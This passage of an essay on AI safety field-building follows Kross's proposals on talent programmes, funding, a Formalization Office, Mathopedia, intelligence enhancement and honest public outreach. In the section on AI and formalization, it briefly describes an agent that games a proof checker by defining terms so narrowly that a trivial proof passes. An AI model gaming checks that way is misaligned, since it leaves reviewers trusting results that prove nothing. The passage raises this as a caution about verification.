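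Selection has also moved towards what Kross wanted. Depending on the mentor, applicants who passed the first stage of MATS's summer 2026 programme faced coding tests, work tests, interviews and reference checks. A work test lets somebody without a famous employer or university show what they can do, although a coding test would not measure the talents Kross thought people overlooked. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded programmes for people outside the usual hiring routes, and most require neither a PhD nor machine learning publications. Application periods are short, and many of the coming winter's programmes had stopped taking applications by October.

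Research funding has also grown. One call for proposals that closed in April 2025 had $40 million available and initially asked applicants for only 300 words. The Alignment Project, a fund set up by UK AISI, has raised £27 million and made its first 60 grants. Anthropic advertised a residency in late 2026 that pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and requires no background in machine learning. Anthropic says framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as AI models improve. Kross hoped somebody would learn to measure similar abilities, but the residency is for professors, founders and senior engineers, who can point to work they have already led.

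Theorists have fewer places to do their research. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, an organisation that mainly supports basic research, some of which is unlikely to succeed. The post estimates that about half of the technical research at MATS was basic, but that half includes interpretability and model evaluations as well as agent foundations.

Competition is now a large part of the problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, an acceptance rate of about 6%, after applications rose 35% in one year. On 2 December 2026, Pranjal Garg described several months of mostly unsuccessful applications in AI safety in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field, but that figure doesn't include the people it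 turned away.

The financial part of the dilemma has eased. Beginners have a better chance of being paid to learn, and can sometimes show their ability in a private test instead of publishing. People outside the programmes still face a conflict between proving their ability and keeping risky ideas secret. A fellow can show such an idea to a mentor, but an applicant without contacts still has good reason to put their best work online. Publication matters inside the programmes too. MATS advertises more than 215 research publications and 17,000 citations, and an idea that a fellow rightly kept private would add to neither number.

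## What did Kross want the field to build and pay for?

Kross wanted funding for a long list of projects, including better training for newcomers. Most of the list is in the July 2023 post on megaprojects, where Kross begins by asking whether alignment is short of talent or money. Kross thought most researchers who took extinction seriously would say talent, but argued that if only very unusual people can do useful work, the field should spend more on finding and training them, and the programmes that do this may be short of money. Kross pointed out that the American government spared little expense on its best physicists and mathematicians in the twentieth century, and that top basketball teams look into anybody over seven feet tall.

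Kross then imagined what a funder as rich as the US federal government could do. It could pay everyone who works only on alignment a basic income with no end date, or move them all, "possibly by force", to one place with low rents. It could shut down large training runs worldwide, run a network of universities devoted to alignment and Yudkowsky's style of rationality, or pay for genetic engineering and intensive training from a young age. It could also find out whether people can learn "security mindset", the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would.

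A donor who agreed that disaster was possible in their lifetime could fund any of these without knowing much about alignment. Kross thought this might be the first list of its kind on LessWrong or the EA Forum, which explains why Kross accused readers in the title of not even trying to have ideas. The EA Forum's *Megaprojects* page defines a megaproject as one that could use $100 million or more a year. Many of Kross's ideas would need far more. Kross admitted that nobody could start them by adding a little money to an existing fund, but hoped that some would work on a smaller scale.

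Several readers disliked the list. One asked how anyone would tell people working on alignment from scammers under a basic income, and noted that ordinary research grants already deal with this. The angriest reply, about training children, came from someone who had felt that people in effective altruism saw them as a potential child saviour, and who told adults to stop speculating about how children could solve their problems. Kross answered that they had not proposed anything military and promised to make the post clearer. Another reader observed that the prodigies they knew of, including Mozart and John von Neumann, had grown up in ordinary families with ambitious parents and extra tutoring, which is weak evidence for a state programme.

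### Whether more people and money would help

People disagreed about how short of money the field was. A reader of the megaprojects post said that most grant-makers had trouble finding projects worth funding, and that each extra person adds burdens to a network but not always benefits. Another knew researchers who were lending cash to colleagues whose promised grants were late. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, from the same summer, reported that the Long-Term Future Fund could not afford all the grants it wanted to make. These accounts are compatible, since a fund can be short of money for this year's applications even if its managers have no idea how to spend a hundred times as much.

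Nate Soares of MIRI had raised a more basic doubt in February 2023, arguing that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, four times as many skilled people would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each strong newcomer instead starts a new line of research that does little to speed up anyone else's. If he is right, more funding would pay for more attempts without making any of them faster.

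More attempts may still be worth funding. If, for illustration, each line of research had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If Wentworth is right to object that beginners tend to have the same few bad ideas, that chance would be lower, because the attempts would tend to fail together.

Very large sums could also make the field worse. In a LessWrong discussion of public funding, one participant predicted that if a government put $100 billion into alignment, useless projects would soon make up more than 90% of the field, and the few people doing useful work would have to trick the system into funding them. Others replied that cancer research had made steady progress, and that alignment still had fewer researchers than linguistics, a fairly small field. The first participant thought the outcome would depend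 on how well the funders understood the subject, and expected politicians to understand almost none of it.

The comparison with cancer supports the sceptic, at least for theory. Even a wasteful cancer programme can be judged by how long patients live, but agent foundations has no such measure, so a funder who can't judge the work must rely mostly on reputation. Kross therefore needs some way of checking results to justify asking for much more money, and one of their cheapest proposals would have provided part of it.

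### The Formalization Office

Kross added three ideas in a comment under the megaprojects post, calling them "much cheaper, though still hokey". One was a Formalization Office, which Kross described more fully in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*. It would pay mathematics graduate students, from inside and outside alignment, to state researchers' claims exactly and prove or disprove them. The students would probably post their findings as comments under the original posts. Kross called this peer review "that doesn't have actual power over you", since an author could ignore it. Kross complained that it shouldn't take months for someone else to formalize one of Wentworth's results, and said the Office could check more work by hiring more students.

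An invented example, much simpler than Wentworth's own theorems, shows how a claim might go through the Office. A researcher posts that any two minds that perfectly predict the same distant thing must reduce the world to the same summary. The student pictures a box of 1,000 switches and a distant meter that shows how many are on. A full description of the box takes 1,000 bits, but the number of switches that are on takes only about 10 and is enough to predict the meter.

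The student must first define "summary". A summary sorts the possible states of the box into groups, and it is *sufficient* if any two states in the same group give the same reading. Under this definition, the researcher is claiming that all sufficient summaries sort the states the same way, which is false. One mind could remember only the total, while another remembers the total and whether the first switch is on. Both predict the meter perfectly, but the second sorts the states into more groups.

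The student can repair the claim by also requiring each summary to be *minimal*, meaning that any two states with the same reading are in the same group. Two states then share a group exactly when they give the same reading. This is true for both minds, so they have the same groups and only the labels can differ.

Real minds tolerate small errors, so the student also tries a version in which each mind only needs to be within one of the true reading. The first mind groups the totals as 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and so on. The second keeps 0 by itself and then groups 1–2, 3–4, 5–6. Both are accurate enough, but someone who knows only that the total is in the first mind's group 2–3 can't tell whether the second mind would put it in 1–2 or 3–4. Exact agreement therefore fails once small errors are allowed. The researcher learns from the student's comment that the claim needed an extra condition and that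 a realistic version needs a different theorem.

The proof also can't reveal a further problem, which is that the student assumed both minds want to predict this meter. A mind that cares about a second meter, connected only to the first 500 switches, needs a different summary. Much of what anyone would want to learn from the natural abstraction hypothesis is whether people and AIs care about the same "meters", and the student assumed the answer in the setup.

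### What AI has done to the proposal

By late 2026, AI could do most of the student's proving. In a *Category Theory* discussion in November 2025, Matteo Capucci already thought that language models were making mathematics much easier to formalize, and that formalization was close to the mainstream.

Checking proofs matters more when they are easy to produce. According to *Treating Math Formalization Like a Codebase, and Where the Agents Cheat* (2026), a podcast episode about AI agents that formalize mathematics, human referees mostly read a proof for plausibility and rely partly on the author's reputation. That works badly when a model can produce pages of convincing argument that contain a hidden mistake. A proof checker solves this problem because it accepts only valid steps, however persuasive the argument is.

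But a checker only tests the proof against the statement it receives, so somebody still has to make sure that the statement is the right one. An agent that only needs to get a proof accepted could define "summary" so narrowly that the switch box has just one. Any two summaries would then trivially agree, and the checker would pass the proof. Proofs about software need the same care. If a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error when it runs a single thread and its input is below a set size, calling the program "verified" would suggest much more than was proved.

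Alignment researchers don't agree on what a goal or an agent is, whereas software engineers broadly agree on what a memory error is. Kross's question about the type signature of an agent was a request for one of the missing definitions. Models can suggest definitions, but somebody has to judge whether one captures what the researcher was worried about. Capucci thought machines lacked the context from outside a task that guides people's choices in their work.

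An Office founded today would therefore need fewer graduate students and more time from people who understand alignment, which is much harder to buy. It would still be worth having, because a quick counterexample can save a theorist months. It would not help much with ideas too dangerous to publish, since Kross's version worked through public comments. A private version would have to keep those ideas away from AI companies, so it could not simply send them to the companies' models.

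### Mathopedia and the security experts

Kross's second cheap proposal was Mathopedia, a wiki that would collect as many explanations as possible for each concept in advanced mathematics, starting with intuitive ones, moving on to technical ones and ending with many examples. The idea came from a high-school calculus class in which Kross couldn't see how to find the volume of a shape made by rotating a curve. None of the teacher's explanations helped, but Kross understood at once when another student used the phrase "domain and range". Kross concluded that a person who pays attention to an explanation and still doesn't understand needs at least one different explanation.

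By the time of the dialogue, Kross also wanted an "armory of mathematical tactics", where a reader could look up the features of a problem and find the field and the particular tools most likely to solve it. This would probably be more valuable for research than explanations of concepts. A newcomer can look up a theorem whose name they know, but someone who has never heard of sufficient statistics would not know to look for them when faced with the switch box.

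One problem raised in the comments on *Dreams of Mathopedia* is that Arbital, an earlier site for explaining mathematics, had failed to attract enough contributors. Kross hoped to do better by giving people credit and showing each newcomer a list of missing examples. Kross had tried to write a sample page on Gödel's incompleteness theorems but lacked the energy and knowledge to finish it. A reader advised choosing a topic Kross found easy and others found hard. Another reader drew a different lesson from the calculus story, that the teacher should have worked out where Kross was stuck and given a better explanation instead of more explanations.

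That second objection is strong, because a wiki can't ask its readers what they have misunderstood, whereas a language model can. One commenter was already suggesting ChatGPT for this. Current models can give a dozen explanations of a concept, answer questions about each, and suggest tools for an unfamiliar problem. That removes most of the reason to build Mathopedia, though a set of explanations and exercises that teachers had tested on students might still be useful. When one reader asked how the site would tell whether people understood a concept or only felt that they did, Kross suggested practice problems, which an AI tutor also needs.

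Kross also wondered whether the field would lose something by making its mathematics easy, since hard, badly written mathematics might filter for intelligence and persistence. But they noted that some people entered alignment without knowing linear algebra, and for those people a clear explanation is plainly better than a filter.

The third proposal was to recruit at universities and conventions that attract top cybersecurity people. Kross gave it one line, but the aim was probably to find people with the security mindset, which is on the larger list. If training can't reliably produce that mindset, the field can recruit people who already have it. This is the easiest of the three proposals to try, and AI has not made it obsolete.

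### Making adults more intelligent

In the dialogue, Kross and the other speaker also discussed making researchers more intelligent. Children's intelligence is easier to raise, for example with iodized salt, and parents can start even earlier by choosing among embryos. But Kross specified adults, expecting powerful AI to arrive before a new generation could grow up and work on alignment. *Overview of some biotech based adult intelligence* makes a similar argument and aims for people at least as capable as today's geniuses, though it concedes that some of its methods would work only for teenagers.

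Kross was sceptical of most methods that people could get. Weak electrical stimulation of the brain through the scalp needs a machine costing under $150, but Kross thought it probably does nothing. They also thought most supposed "smart drugs" help mainly people with a deficiency. Their favourite was focused ultrasound, which can act on parts of the brain without surgery. But even an ordinary ultrasound machine cost around $25,000, and the ones for this purpose cost more. The science is also at an early stage. When researchers pooled 47 studies of healthy volunteers, they found only statistical trends in which settings excite a brain region and which suppress it. Kross was wary of brain implants, which require surgery.

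Kross was also unimpressed by "cyborgism", or working closely with language models. They estimated that more than 80% of the discussion amounted to "use the LLM to do stuff", which they thought might speed up AI and was nowhere near as powerful as genetic enhancement or a brain-computer interface. That comparison is now out of date, because researchers get more practical help from language models than from any of the biological methods Kross preferred. Kross's worry about speeding up AI has held up better, because the same models help people build more capable AI faster.

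The other speaker suggested that people willing to donate a kidney should volunteer their brains for safety trials instead. Kross objected that early trials would probably be for patients with diseases such as Alzheimer's, and that it would be "pretty horrific" to put heavy social pressure on people to experiment on their brains. Kross thought anyone promoting the trials should go no further than telling people that the option exists or describing their own experience. That limit could be hard to keep in a movement where people often ask whether they are doing enough good.

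Funding was also scarce. Kross asked on the EA Forum why nobody, such as Open Philanthropy, had funded a well-known LessWrong proposal to edit adults' genes. A user called titotal pointed to a paragraph in the proposal, which titotal took to mean that the author had sent the idea to a number of experts and they had said it probably wouldn't work. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) still lists reliable gene editing, and editing many places in the genome at once, among the major unsolved challenges.

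Funders have become somewhat more interested in such work. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, by a grant adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, invites applications in 2026 and discusses projects that might speed up human intelligence amplification. The fund is a possible answer to Kross's question about who pays for this work.

A commenter on *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* thought the whole direction was "not wise", because humanity's intelligence already exceeded its wisdom and the indirect effects would be disastrous. Someone, probably the other speaker, conceded in reply that enhancement could damage parts of the mind and society that nobody fully understands, but proposed weighing harms and benefits as the work went on. The commenter answered that nobody would be able to stop when the harms became too great, since most of them would come from things the calculation had left out.

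*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a better answer to part of this objection. It argues that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, so making them share human values would be a much smaller problem than it is for AI. But enhanced people with human values might still choose to work on dangerous AI, as plenty of ordinary people already do, and an AI company could hire enhanced engineers as easily as MIRI could. The book's website assumes that AI development has been halted, and the plan would be much safer then than during the race Kross expected.

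### Honest outreach to the public

These projects all aim at a small number of unusually able people, while the January 2024 post on mass outreach is about everyone else. In a comment, Kross explained that "principled" meant making arguments about extinction that reach a mass audience without lying. Kross did not consider it manipulative to tell people that the issue is complicated, that they understandably don't want to study it, and that ordinary caution is reason enough to demand more safety.

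A reader, Rana Dexsin, doubted that anyone would listen, because many people online already saw AI as a way to steal artists' work and would dismiss anyone who suggested that it might become powerful. Kross replied that the message was for people who might use ChatGPT for fun or see AI as one more thing in the headlines. Dexsin accepted this correction.

Kross wanted campaigners to be very careful, because the first account people hear tends to shape what they think afterwards. A campaign should therefore say openly that some minor detail might be wrong, and explain why the danger would remain. This is good advice, but the message contrasts extinction with an "unnecessary slowdown", and a delay could also lead to deaths if AI would have produced new medicines sooner. A person might still prefer the delay, but a fully honest campaign would have to mention this risk, which would make the message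 harder to keep simple.

Kross was probably right that the field had neglected the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety excluded ordinary people by design, because its members preferred long technical posts and private meetings with people in power. Kross thought the exceptions were worth looking for even if mass persuasion would be dishonest or harmful nine times out of ten.
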